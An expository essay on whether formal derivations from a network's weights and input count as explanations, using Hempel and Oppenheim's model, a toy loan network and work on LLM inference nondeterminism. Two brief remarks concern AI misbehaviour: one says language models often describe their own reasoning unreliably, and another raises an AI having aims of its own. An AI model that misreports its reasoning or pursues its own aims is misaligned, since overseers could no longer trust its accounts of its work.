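# Adequate explanations of neural network behaviour, and whether formal derivations can provide them

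## What an explanation of a network's output consists of

A neural network is a program that turns numbers into other numbers through layers of simple arithmetic. Training adjusts the settings of that arithmetic to fit a large set of examples. Networks classify medical images, score loan applications and write text, and the people who rely on them often want to know why a network gave the answer it did. Research on this question is called explainable AI or interpretability.

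Anyone who has a network's settings and the input can recompute the output and write down every step, which gives a complete proof that the network produces that output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this the straightforward explanation. They note that it is always available but typically not a good one, because it is neither concise nor illuminating. A good explanation therefore needs something more than a valid proof, and it is hard to say what. Philosophers of science were working on the same problem in the 1940s, using examples such as thermometers and planets, and their vocabulary also applies to networks.

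### Explanandum, explanans and derivation

*Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) divides an explanation into two parts. The explanandum is the sentence that describes the puzzling fact, and the explanans is the set of sentences that account for it. In the paper's opening example, somebody plunges a mercury thermometer into hot water, and the mercury column drops for a moment and then rises quickly. The explanans contains particular facts (a glass tube partly full of mercury goes into hot water) and general laws (glass and mercury both expand when they warm up, mercury much more than glass, and glass conducts heat poorly). The tube warms and expands first, so the column drops. Then the heat reaches the mercury and the column rises.

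A derivation connects the explanans to the explanandum. It is a list of statements, each of which is either a premise or follows from earlier statements by a rule of logic or arithmetic. Hempel and Oppenheim also required a sound explanation to have true premises and a valid deduction, among other conditions.

Their definition takes the explanandum to be a sentence describing the phenomenon, not the phenomenon itself. Writers on explainable AI use the term more loosely. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of methods for evaluating explanations, takes the explanandum to be a model or a model's decision, such as an image classifier's output for one picture. The older definition works better for checking a derivation, because a derivation has to end in a particular sentence, and many different sentences are true of a single decision.

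### A loan network small enough to check by hand

Suppose a lender uses a network with four yes-or-no inputs, 1 for yes and 0 for no. They are *a* (high income), *b* (steady job), *c* (savings) and *d* (an address in a certain postcode). The inputs pass through a layer of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers, the weights, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. Here the function is ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, which leaves positive numbers as they are and replaces negative ones with 0. The network has two such units and combines them into a score:

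h1 = ReLU(a + b + 0.2d − 1)

h2 = ReLU(b + c − 1)

score = h1 + h2 − 0.5

A decision threshold comes last. The network approves the loan if the score is above 0 and refuses it otherwise.

An applicant who has all four features is written (1,1,1,1). For this applicant, the first unit gives 1 + 1 + 0.2 − 1 = 1.2 and the second gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The score is 1.2 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.7, and the network approves. This arithmetic is already a derivation. Its premises are the weights, the definition of ReLU, the threshold and the four facts about the applicant, and its conclusion is the sentence "the network approves applicant (1,1,1,1)". A derivation that calculates an output step by step from the weights and one input is called a computation trace.

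Traces of real networks have the same form but are much longer. In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) discuss a hospital system that uses an 18-layer network to grade breast tissue density in mammograms. To explain one of its classifications, they propose listing the weights at every node, the connections, the numbers that encode the image, and the rule that assigns the image to the most probable class. They think this list is a genuine explanation however long it gets, and that its length only makes it harder for people to understand.

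The loan network is small enough to list all 16 possible applicants:

| Income *a* | Job *b* | Savings *c* | Score if *d* = 0 | Score if *d* = 1 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | refuse |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.3 | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.3 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.3 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | approve |
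| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.7 | approve |

The network approves exactly when the applicant has a steady job and also has a high income or savings. That covers 6 of the 16 cases.

### Fixing the explanandum

The postcode affects the score in six of the eight rows but never changes the decision. If applicant (1,1,1,1) had a different postcode, the score would fall from 1.7 to 1.5, but the application would still be approved. An engineer who wants to know why the score is 1.7 therefore needs to know about the postcode, but mentioning it would mislead an applicant who wants to know why they were approved. We can judge an explanation of this network only after specifying which statement it is meant to explain, such as "the score is 1.7" or "the application was approved".

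*Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) uses a similar example to criticise methods that give each input feature an importance weight. The example system has three yes-or-no features, computes the score A1 + A2 + 10·A1·A3 + 10·A2·A3, and decides "yes" if the score is 1 or more. With all three features present, the score is 22. A feature's Shapley value, a measure from game theory, is the average amount it raises the score when the features are added one at a time, taken over every possible order. A3 has the highest value, 10, while A1 and A2 have 6 each. Yet A3 can never affect the decision. When A1 and A2 are both absent, A3 adds nothing to the score, and when either is present, the score is already at least 1 without A3. When Shapley values are calculated for the decision instead of the score, A1 and A2 get 0.5 each and A3 gets 0.

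In the same calculation on the loan network, starting from an applicant with none of the four features, the postcode accounts for about 0.13 of the 2.2 points that applicant (1,1,1,1) gains, and for no part of the approval. Both results are correct. A lender who sends out the score's breakdown as the reasons for the decision has explained the score, but the applicant asked about the decision.

Score or decision is only one of the choices. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, offers a scheme for sorting the others. He splits supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, into five parts:

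- S, the system in the world, such as borrowers and their repayments
- D, the dataset sampled from it
- F, the function from inputs to outputs
- M, the model that computes this function
- O, the optimisation procedure that trained the model

An "interpretability type" states which parts do the explaining and which part they explain, in the form explanans → explanandum.

The question "Why did the network approve this applicant?" is about a single output, and the usual type of explanation for it is M → one value of F. Most explainable-AI methods address questions of this kind, including heat maps that mark the pixels an image classifier relied on.

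Explaining a network's overall behaviour is different from explaining a single output. The loan network's weights and threshold explain why it approves 6 of 16 possible applicants, but explaining its accuracy also requires facts about borrowers, because accuracy compares the network's outputs with what real borrowers went on to do. Erasmus and colleagues use the hospital system's weights to explain a single classification. They argue that its agreement with expert assessments (77 percent across four density categories in testing, 90 percent in clinical use) needs a statistical explanation, and they point to the training procedure and the mammograms, including the 41,479 in the training set. Räz asks a more general question: why do large networks do well on new data when they have so many adjustable parameters that one would expect them to fit the quirks of their training examples? He found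 several promising proposals but no satisfactory answer.

The trace doesn't explain why the weight on the postcode is 0.2, because it takes that value as a premise. An explanation of the weight has to draw on the data D and the optimisation procedure O, so its type is {D, O} → M. For example, the lender's old records may have favoured that postcode, but the weights are also compatible with many other explanations.

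Räz uses the scheme to show that people affected by a decision may need facts about a model's inner workings even if they ask only about its outputs. The common assumption that they have no use for such facts confuses the explanandum with the explanans. An applicant who cares only about the decision may still need an answer that includes facts about the model or its training.

The scheme also separates understanding *of* a model from understanding *with* a model, which uses the model as a source of premises to explain something about the world. The two can differ in credit scoring, where a model can give a characteristic a large share of the score even though it adds little information about default. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) measures how much one characteristic adds to what a lender knows about default once the rest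 of the record is known. If the risk of default is 10 percent without information on card use and 20 percent with it, the odds have risen by a factor of 2.25. If a record contains two entries for the same missed payment, neither adds anything by this measure, because each is redundant given the other.

### "Why approved, and not refused?"

Many why-questions contain an unstated comparison. *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (2026) gives the example of a classifier that labels an animal a zebra because it has stripes and eats plants. The stripes explain why the label is zebra rather than horse, since horses also eat plants, but only the diet explains why it is zebra rather than tiger, since tigers also have stripes.

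The loan network behaves the same way. Applicants (1,0,1,1) and (0,1,0,1) both score −0.3, exactly 2 points below applicant (1,1,1,1), but the two gaps have different explanations. The steady job explains the gap with (1,0,1,1), while income and savings explain the gap with (0,1,0,1).

Sometimes the applicant wants to know what would have turned the approval into a refusal, without comparing themselves to anyone else. Fernández-Loría and colleagues define the answer as a set of features where changing all of them changes the decision, but changing only some of them does not. If "changing" means switching a 1 to a 0, applicant (1,1,1,1) has two such sets, neither of which includes the postcode. One contains only the steady job. The other contains income and savings, since losing just one of them would not change the approval.

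In lending, the choice of comparison group can determine which reason a refused applicant is given. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated an applicant who had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53 percent of the available revolving credit. Compared with a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed, the delinquency contributed most to the gap in scores. They then kept the same applicant and model but compared the applicant with passing applicants whose delinquency histories were more similar. That group used 27 percent of their credit on average, and credit use became the largest contribution. Regulation B, the American rule that covers notices of credit refusal, does not single out one comparison. Its official interpretations describe comparing the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score, and also with all applicants. "The score was too low" therefore doesn't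 fully specify what needs explaining unless the comparison group is also given.

Some researchers think that all explanations are contrastive. Räz disagrees, and the loan network example supports him. If a function is simple enough, a full description of it answers the open question "why did this applicant get this output?" The table above is such a description, and it answers every question that contrasts one applicant with another. Räz also points out that a contrast can hide what most needs scrutiny. An applicant who hears "you would have needed a steady job" learns how to get a different output, but is not prompted to ask whether the lender should have used this network at all, or put a postcode into it. A network with millions of inputs has no such table, so a contrastive question may be the only manageable one, and it is then worth asking who chose the contrast.

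### Why the model gave the answer, and why the answer is correct

People who ask "Why did the model give this answer?" sometimes mean "Why should anyone believe it?" These are different questions, and a proof that the network gives an answer does not prove that the answer is correct. The trace for applicant (1,1,1,1) proves that the network approves the applicant, but it gives no reason to think that the applicant will repay. An equally valid trace exists for every output of a badly trained network.

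Mathematicians can verify an AI-written proof without knowing how the model found it. Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a formal proof. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how mathematicians, who cannot personally verify every result they need, have tended to rely on authors they know and journals they trust. With a formal proof, they can build on a result wherever it appeared. Lean needs no information about who or what produced the proof, so the check reveals nothing about its source. If Lean accepts a model's proof, the theorem is true. How the model found the proof is a separate question, since a human could have written the same lines by reasoning differently.

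OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents proofs found by an internal version of the company's Astra model, including proofs of new upper bounds on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space. For each result, OpenAI released a Lean certificate, which settles whether the proof is correct, and the model's narration of its thinking, which is offered as an account of how it found the proof. But the narration is itself an output of the model, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite several studies in which language models failed to describe reliably the process behind their outputs. An explanation of how the model found a proof would therefore need checking against the model.

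Ayonrinde and Jaburi give zero-knowledge proofs as an extreme example of the separation. These are cryptographic procedures that convince a listener that a statement is true without revealing why. They view a model's track record similarly. If an AI recommends a stock, its past successes give an investor reason to believe the recommendation but no information about the company. The investor may reasonably want that information, particularly if the AI could have aims of its own.

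A derivation whose last line is about the network is usually relevant to why the network behaved as it did, while one whose last line is about borrowers or spheres is usually relevant to whether the network's answer is right.

### What a reviewer should ask

With the explanandum in writing, a reviewer can put these questions to a proposed explanation:

- Does the explanandum follow from the premises, and are the premises true?
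- Which premises could change or disappear without making any difference to the explanandum?
- Would the same method produce a derivation for any fact whatever?
- Which features of this input are enough to guarantee the decision?
- If the explanation replaces the network with a simpler rule, how often do the two agree?
- Does the network really run the algorithm that the explanation describes?
- How much shorter is the proof than a check of every case?
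- If there is no proof, how much of the behaviour remains a coincidence?
- What can the reader now predict or decide that they could not before?

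## Checking a derivation from weights and input against the logical conditions

A reviewer can check a computation trace line by line for errors, but finding none does not settle whether the trace is an explanation. In 1948, Hempel and Oppenheim proposed four conditions for an adequate explanation, and philosophers who disagree about whether neural networks are explainable still argue over whether a trace meets them.

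### The four conditions of 1948

On this account, a sound explanation meets all of the following conditions:

1. The explanandum follows logically from the explanans.
2. The explanans contains general laws, and the derivation needs them.
3. The explanans has empirical content, meaning that some experiment or observation could test it, at least in principle.
4. The sentences in the explanans are true.

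Philosophers call this the deductive-nomological model of explanation, from the Greek *nomos*, meaning law. The premises usually include particular facts as well, such as the thermometer being in hot water, but they don't have to. Astronomers can explain how double stars move in general by deriving their motion from the laws of celestial mechanics alone.

The condition that the premises have empirical content is strictly redundant. If the explanandum describes something observable and follows from the premises, then the premises have at least one testable consequence. Hempel and Oppenheim listed the condition anyway because some explanations proposed in the natural and social sciences failed it.

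They also considered requiring only that the available evidence strongly support the premises, not that the premises be true. They rejected this because an explanation could then be correct one year and stop being correct the next, when new evidence turned up. People would normally say that it had never been correct. Likewise, if an engineer computes a trace from an outdated copy of the weights, the trace never explained what the current network did, however good the engineer's reasons for trusting the file.

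The model also counts an explanation as fully adequate only if someone who had the premises in time could have used them to predict the event. "The car overturned because a tyre burst at high speed" is not fully adequate, because it includes no law that would have let anyone predict that this car would overturn.

### The loan decision as a derivation

For applicant (1,1,1,1), the trace has four general premises, which hold for every applicant (a, b, c, d) whose details the network receives:

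- L1: h1 = ReLU(a + b + 0.2d − 1)
- L2: h2 = ReLU(b + c − 1)
- L3: score = h1 + h2 − 0.5
- L4: the network approves if the score is above 0, and refuses otherwise

It has one particular premise:

- C1: for this applicant, a = b = c = d = 1

The arithmetic is the same as before, but each step now rests on a numbered premise. L1 and L2, applied to C1, give h1 = 1.2 and h2 = 1. L3 then gives the score of 1.7, and L4 gives the approval.

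The conclusion follows by substitution and arithmetic, so the trace meets the first condition. L1 to L4 are general in form, and the derivation needs them because the applicant's four features don't entail any decision by themselves. Anyone with access to the network can test the premises by entering an application and looking at the result, and anyone with the network's file can check that they are true. A clerk could also have predicted the approval by hand before the computer produced it, so the trace is better for prediction than the burst tyre explanation.

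The doubtful step is the one from "general in form" to "law". Much of the philosophical dispute turns on it.

### Complexity and the indefeasibility thesis

Erasmus and colleagues think that a derivation from weights and input meets the logical conditions for a network of any size. Under their indefeasibility thesis, making an explanation more complex does not make the phenomenon any less explainable. They propose this thesis against the common belief that accuracy trades off against explainability, which assumes that accurate networks tend to be complex and that complex networks are unexplainable.

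Erasmus and colleagues illustrate their argument with a steel ball bearing that moves across a flat table when someone brings a magnet close. A short explanation uses the law that magnets attract ferrous metals. A physicist could replace that law with several more detailed laws that together entail it, covering the bearing's motion and the force on its volume, and could add measurements of friction and the starting distance. This explanation is harder to understand, but the movement still follows from laws and facts, which is all the model requires. They make parallel arguments for statistical, causal and mechanistic accounts of explanation.

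They then apply the deductive model to the mammogram classifier, a ResNet-18, which is a standard image-recognition network. Its weights and connections replace L1 to L3, its rule of choosing the most probable class replaces L4, and the encoded image replaces C1. If the four-line loan derivation is an explanation, a derivation of the same form with millions of lines should be one too.

The argument is sound about validity, since a valid deduction does not become invalid by being long. But length makes it harder to meet the condition that every premise be true, because each weight is a premise. If a clerk copies the postcode weight as 0.3 instead of 0.2, the score comes out as 1.8 and the approval still follows, as it did in fact. Yet one premise is false, so by the 1948 standard the derivation explains nothing. A reviewer who checks only that the last line matches the network's output would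 miss the error. In a trace with millions of premises, no person will find it by reading, so software has to compare the premises with the file.

Erasmus and colleagues accept that their thesis counts many bad explanations as explanations. They think it is still worth holding because it separates explanation from understanding, which writers on machine learning often confuse. Having an explanation of a phenomenon is necessary for understanding it, but not sufficient.

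### An output value among the premises

Erasmus and colleagues want the mammogram derivation to explain why the system put image *I* in class *c*, but they mistakenly include "the output value *c*" among its premises.

If *c* means the classification, the conclusion is already one of the premises. The derivation is then valid only because any statement follows from itself, and it would remain valid if the weights were missing or wrong. Hempel and Oppenheim call this complete self-explanation. They give the example of deriving "Mary is blonde" from the law of gravitation and the sentence "Mary is blonde and blue-eyed". The law is true, but it is not part of the reason for Mary's hair colour, since the sentence about Mary entails the conclusion without it. The requirement that the laws be necessary for the derivation rules out such cases.

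On a more charitable reading, *c* means the raw numbers in the network's last layer, before the system picks the most probable class. The derivation then uses one general premise, the rule for picking the class, but it still doesn't use the weights or the image. The equivalent for the loan network would be to start from the premise "the score was 1.7" and apply the threshold. That would explain why a score of 1.7 led to an approval, but not why the applicant got that score.

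Deleting the output value from the premises repairs the derivation. In the loan derivation, 1.7 is only a result of the calculation, so the premises don't need it. The same is true of the mammogram classifier, because its weights and the encoded image determine the last layer's numbers. The paper describes how the weights "produced the output value", which suggests that this is the intended derivation.

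It is easy to use a network's intermediate values as premises by mistake. Engineers often save these values during a run, and a trace that takes them as premises takes less computation to produce than one that recomputes them. The explanation then omits everything before the last saved value. A reviewer can catch this by asking for a list of premises and checking that each one is either a setting of the network or part of the input.

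Partial self-explanation is harder to rule out. If the explanandum is "the applicant has savings and was approved", its first half repeats a premise. Hempel and Oppenheim noticed that such overlap also occurs, less obviously, in ordinary explanations. They found no principled place to draw a line, so they did not forbid it. They tried to state the ban on complete self-explanation in formal logic, but theorems published in 1961 showed that their definition still let almost any theory explain almost any fact.

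### A valid explanation and a poor one

For a network *f* that turns input *x* into output *y*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe the trace as a formal proof that f(x) = y. In a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), they grade the trace against qualities that philosophers have wanted in scientific explanations. They count it as a valid explanation of the network because it refers to real parts of the model, follows the computation from start to finish without gaps, and makes predictions that could turn out false. They also give it full marks for accuracy and consistency.

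The derivation does badly on most of the other conditions. It compresses nothing, since it repeats all the weights. It treats each input separately, so the trace for one applicant does not help with the next. It predicts nothing new. And someone could slightly change a single weight without visibly affecting performance, so the behaviour does not determine the details of the explanation.

One of these low marks directly contradicts Erasmus and colleagues. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that the trace is "not nomological" because it supplies no general laws or principles. If the trace is not nomological in the sense the 1948 model requires, it fails the second condition, and a network's output has no deductive-nomological explanation of this kind.

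### Can anyone verify the weights?

The most detailed attack on the indefeasibility thesis is in Páez's *Axe the X in XAI*, which argues that the thesis is either trivial or false. It is trivial if "explanation" means the causes of an output, known or unknown, because every output has causes, and false if "explanation" means a true description that somebody could write down. Erasmus and colleagues say they mean written explanations, so they have to answer the charge that the thesis is false.

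Páez argues that nobody can know whether the premises of a trace are true, because nobody has direct access to a network's hidden layers. He cites the identifiability problem, which is that many different settings of a network's parameters give equally good results, and some give exactly the same results. For example, swapping the loan network's two units, so that the first computes ReLU(b + c − 1) and the second computes ReLU(a + b + 0.2d − 1), leaves all 16 scores the same, so a person who sees only the scores cannot tell which version is running.

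The lender, however, can open the file of weights and read which unit comes first. Identifiability is a problem of working out parameters from data, so it does not arise for someone who can look the parameters up. Ayonrinde and Jaburi take this access for granted and treat it as one way that studying networks is easier than studying nature.

The objection still applies to outsiders. An applicant who receives a trace from the lender cannot confirm any of the weights in it, and neither can a customer who uses a company's model over the internet. They have to take the word of whoever holds the file that the premises are true. Even the lender needs some evidence that its file is the one the computer was using on the day of the decision. These are ordinary problems of record-keeping and access, and an auditor with the right powers can solve them. They give no reason to think that the true description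 is, as Páez puts it, "forever inaccessible to human subjects".

### Weights and input features

Páez also objects that even someone who could see all the weights would not know how to connect them with the features of the input. In a linear system, each input contributes to the output independently of the others. But in a network with functions like ReLU, the effect of changing one input depends on the values of the others, so no single lawlike statement can express how an input relates to the output.

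The description of networks is accurate. In the loan network, savings add 1 point to an applicant's score if the applicant has a steady job and nothing otherwise, so savings have no single contribution. In a large network, with many layers of such interactions, a person reading the weights would learn very little about what any pixel or word does.

None of this affects the derivation. The trace for each applicant is exact, whether or not anybody can summarise the role of savings across all applicants. The four conditions do not require a premise about each feature, or premises that mean anything to the reader. Páez has identified something that people want from an explanation and that a trace does not give them. He draws a similar conclusion and proposes that the field should stop trying to define explanation and aim for understanding, in the sense of being able to use a system successfully.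 Erasmus and colleagues could accept most of that, since they regard understanding as what complexity threatens.

### Is there a law in the trace?

The most serious objection is that a list of weights is not a law. Páez quotes Hempel's later insistence that no law is equivalent to a finite string of statements about particular things. "The weight on income in the first unit is 1" is such a statement, and combining millions of them does not produce a general truth. Páez adds that a trained model is the wrong kind of thing to describe with laws, because it is a custom-made device fitted to one set of data for a single purpose.

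Hempel and Oppenheim gave their own example of a true generalisation that is not a law. If a basket contains only red apples, "Every apple in this basket is red" is true and general in form, but it doesn't explain why any one of the apples is red.

One reply is that the weights never had to be laws. They can join the applicant's features among the particular facts, and the general premise can be the rule for the whole design:

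For any weights *w* and any input *x*, a network of this design with weights *w* gives the output F(w, x).

Galileo's law for bodies falling near the Earth's surface follows from Newton's laws together with two particular facts, the Earth's mass and radius. In the same way, "this network approves everyone who has a steady job and savings" follows from the rule for the design together with the network's weights. It does not matter that only four possible applicants fit that description. Hempel and Oppenheim allowed that the statement "all sixteen ice cubes in this refrigerator's tray are colder than 10 °C" could count as lawlike because it follows from broader laws, which the statement that the apples are red does not.

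A weakness of the reply is that the rule is true by definition, since a network of this design is one that computes F. Hempel and Oppenheim let statements like "a rose is a rose" count as laws, but they required the laws in an explanation, taken together, to have factual content. Without such content, the rule is unnecessary in the loan network's derivation, because "This network has this design, these weights and this input" already entails the approval, given only arithmetic. The premises are then all particular facts, so the derivation fails the second condition after all.

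To find a premise that is both general and factual, it helps to go back to the explanandum. "f(1,1,1,1) = approve" is a statement of mathematics, and the trace proves it in the way that Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe. "The lender's computer approved the applicant on Tuesday" reports an event, and no amount of arithmetic can prove that an event took place. The proof of the event needs a premise that connects the machine with the mathematics:

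Whenever the lender's computer receives an input *x*, it returns f(x).

This premise is a much better candidate for a law than the sentence about the apples. It covers applications that nobody has submitted. It could be false, for instance if the computer had faulty memory or someone had installed a different file, and tests could reveal that. It also supports conclusions about what would have happened in other cases. If applicant (0,1,0,1) had applied, the computer would have refused the application, whereas nobody thinks that a green apple would have turned red if it had been put in the basket. The premise names a particular machine, but Hempel and Oppenheim allowed derivative laws about particular objects, such as a law of free fall on the Moon. This premise would derive from the broader laws that govern electronic circuits.

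With this premise added, the trace meets all four conditions, but it has little empirical content. Apart from the record of what the applicant entered, its only factual claim is that this machine computes this function. The laws in the thermometer explanation apply to all glass and all mercury, while the general premise here applies to one computer. This difference in scope also explains the disagreement over whether a trace is nomological. Erasmus and colleagues need a premise that holds across the inputs of one network, which a trace can include. Ayonrinde and Jaburi look for principles that hold across networks, and a trace has none.

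Holmberg (2022), in *Towards Benchmarking Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, starts from the same deductive-nomological model and concludes that a neural network cannot produce a scientifically valid explanation. He argues that a network's function comes from its training data, without any theory of the subject matter, whereas researchers usually model a phenomenon by deriving predictions from a theory that could turn out false.

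In an example from his study, an image classifier labelled a photograph of a horse "Great Dane". Its list of 1,000 possible labels did not include "horse", and the network had no mechanism for detecting that the picture was outside its competence. Even without a theory of horses, a trace would explain why the classifier produced that label, but it would not explain why anything in the picture should count as evidence for a dog. For that question, the lack of a theory is a real gap, but the question is about animals rather than the machine's output.

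### When the same input gives different outputs

The premise that a machine computes a certain function is often false for large language models if the function is supposed to take only the prompt and return the generated text. For other machines, the premise is usually so safe that nobody states it.

These models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the network gives every possible token a score. A setting called "temperature" controls how much randomness goes into choosing the next token. If operators set it to zero, the program always picks the token with the highest score, so the same prompt ought to produce the same text every time.

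Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* by running four models at temperature zero on 12 set-ups, which combined two types of graphics processor, two or four processors at a time, and three batch sizes (the number of prompts processed together). They did this in three number formats: BF16 and FP16, which use 16 bits for each number, and FP32, which uses 32 and so rounds less. The table gives the standard deviation of each model's accuracy across the 12 set-ups on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. Every entry would be zero if the set-up made no difference.

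| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15% | 5.74% | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60% | 6.00% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71% | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92% | 1.30% | 0 |

The two DeepSeek models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, so small differences have more steps over which to grow. With BF16, the length of their answers to the same question typically varied by about 9,000 tokens. FP32 removed the variation on this test and nearly all of it on the others, where the standard deviation of accuracy was at most 0.37 percent on mathematics and easy programming problems.

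The cause is rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. Yuan and colleagues give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16. The next BF16 number after 1 is about 1.0078, so the computer has to round anything in between. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is just large enough for the total to round up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 then changes nothing.

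A network's scores come from very many such sums, and sometimes the two leading tokens have almost equal probabilities. In one pair of runs, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent on one set-up. On the other, it gave "have" 46.65 percent and "know" 46.64 percent. The two answers then continued from different words, and no later step makes them match again.

Users can see this variation even on a single service with fixed hardware. Thinking Machines, an AI company, asked a Qwen model for 1,000 completions of one prompt at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. Its *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) attributes the variation to batch size, the number of prompts a server handles together, which rises when the server is busy. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that batch size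 affects how the software splits up long sums. A model's answer to one person can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. Many engineers had blamed the fact that a graphics processor runs many calculations at once and may finish them in any order, but when Thinking Machines repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on such a processor, the results were identical to the last bit.

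A model's output can still change with the batch it runs in. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes running one fixed prompt through Qwen3-8B, alone and in four kinds of batch. In a batch of eight identical prompts, the output diverged from the solo output at token 58, while the outputs in the three larger batches matched the solo output. One prompt cannot show how common such differences are. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out that model evaluations and software tests still routinely assume that they don't occur.

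Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that experiments on networks are "perfectly reproducible", and even Páez grants that a trained model does not behave randomly. Both statements are true of the network as a mathematical function, but they may not hold for a computer that runs it.

A language model's output can still be explained. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) notes that a computation can be fully determined for a given batch and still change with the batch that a request lands in. The function therefore has more inputs than the prompt. A correct trace has to include the number format, the hardware and software, and the size and shape of the batch among its premises, and the output then follows from them. Few operators record all of this for every request, so someone who later reruns the prompt to explain an output may correctly derive a different text.

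Operators can also ensure that the simpler premise holds, namely that the machine computes a function of the prompt alone. Thinking Machines rewrote the summing routines so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch, and all 1,000 completions were identical. LMSYS has built those routines into SGLang, its software for serving language models. A reviewer can ask whether the operator has switched them on.

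How much this matters depends on what the trace is meant to explain. On a machine that uses BF16, the loan network's score for applicant (1,1,1,1) is 1.703125, the closest number to 1.7 that the format can represent. A trace that ends in "the score is 1.7" is therefore slightly wrong about that machine, but one that ends in "the network approves" is right, because no applicant's score is close enough to 0 for rounding to change the decision.

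### What a passed check establishes

When a trace passes, the reviewer knows that the decision came from these weights and this input, and that they could have predicted it. This is useful when an applicant disputes a refusal. If the trace ends in "approve", something other than the network caused the refusal, such as a clerk, a later filter or a different version of the file.

The check does not show which premises mattered. The trace for applicant (1,1,1,1) includes the postcode weight, and the four conditions do not exclude it, although the postcode never changes a decision. Erasmus and colleagues accept this consequence even when an explanation of why salt dissolved includes the irrelevant premise that a magic spell was cast on it. They say that such a premise makes the explanation markedly worse but does not stop it from being an explanation.

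## Finding premises that make no difference

The four conditions of 1948 allow irrelevant premises because a conclusion that follows deductively from some premises still follows if any other statement is added to them. Logicians call this monotonicity. Salmon calls it the weakening principle in *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, a history of the debate over explanation.

An irrelevant premise is a true premise that someone could drop or replace without changing whether the explanandum holds. In the loan derivation, "The applicant applied on a Tuesday" would be an irrelevant premise. If we add it, the approval still follows, the premises are still true, and the derivation still needs L1 to L4. Hempel and Oppenheim required that a derivation need its laws, but not that it need every particular fact.

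A stricter rule could ban every premise the derivation doesn't need. This would remove the premise about Tuesday, but not an irrelevant condition within the law itself.

### Hexed salt and birth control pills

The philosopher Henry Kyburg published the standard example in 1965. A sample of table salt dissolves in water, and the proposed explanation is that somebody cast a dissolving spell on it and that all table salt under such a spell dissolves in water. The spell has no effect, and the law is true only because all table salt dissolves in water.

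This derivation meets the 1948 conditions. The premises entail that the salt dissolves, they are true, and anyone can test them by casting the spell on salt and putting it in water. The derivation also needs its law, because the facts about the spell and the salt don't entail that the salt dissolves without it. Hempel and Oppenheim accepted generalisations as lawlike if they followed from broader laws. "All hexed salt dissolves" follows from the broader law about salt, so a defender of the model who denied that it is a law would be disagreeing with them.

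Salmon's example has the same structure. It derives the fact that John Jones has not become pregnant in the past year from the premises that he has regularly taken his wife's birth control pills and that every man who regularly takes them avoids pregnancy. Again the argument is valid, its premises are true and testable, and the conclusion does not follow without the general premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* points out that anyone who denies that this premise is a law needs a principled reason, and that philosophers have not agreed on one.

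The loan network supplies a third case:

- Every applicant with a high income, a steady job and an address in the postcode gets approved.
- Applicant (1,1,1,1) has a high income, a steady job and an address in the postcode.
- Therefore the network approves applicant (1,1,1,1).

The general premise is true and follows from the weights. The postcode is irrelevant, but deleting it from the second line makes the argument invalid, because the general premise then no longer applies to the applicant. A reviewer who tests only whether each premise is needed would therefore keep the postcode.

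Hempel later added a relevance condition, but only for statistical explanations. Most people with a streptococcus infection recover quickly on penicillin. This seems to explain why a particular patient recovered quickly, but that explanation fails once a doctor finds that the patient's strain resists penicillin. Hempel therefore required the statistical law to be as specific as current knowledge allows. Deductive explanations meet this requirement automatically, because if all salt dissolves, so does every narrower kind of salt, including hexed salt.

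### What the reply about hexed salt concedes

Erasmus and colleagues defend the view that an explanation can contain irrelevant premises by considering two changes to a good explanation of why salt dissolves. Adding claims about hexed salt to "all salt dissolves" makes the explanation worse, but it is still an explanation. It stops being one if we replace "all salt dissolves" with "all and only hexed salt dissolves", because the new law conflicts with what chemists know.

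Kyburg's derivation falls between these cases. Its only law, "all hexed salt dissolves", is true, but the derivation doesn't contain the better law about all salt. It is still an explanation by the standard that Erasmus and colleagues use, which is a sound deduction with an essential lawlike premise. Deleting the spell alone would not improve it, because that would leave no law about ordinary salt.

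The reply saves the claim that networks are explainable by weakening it to mean that a suitable derivation exists, even if that derivation gives the postcode as a reason for the approval. Erasmus and colleagues leave it to methods of interpretation to turn poor explanations into better ones. They also grant that Woodward's theory of explanation, which relies on interventions, may help with relevance, but they leave it out of their standard because they think it brings in pragmatic matters, such as whether an explanation is satisfying. However, the table of 16 applicants shows whether the postcode can change a decision, and that does not depend on whether anyone finds the explanation satisfying.

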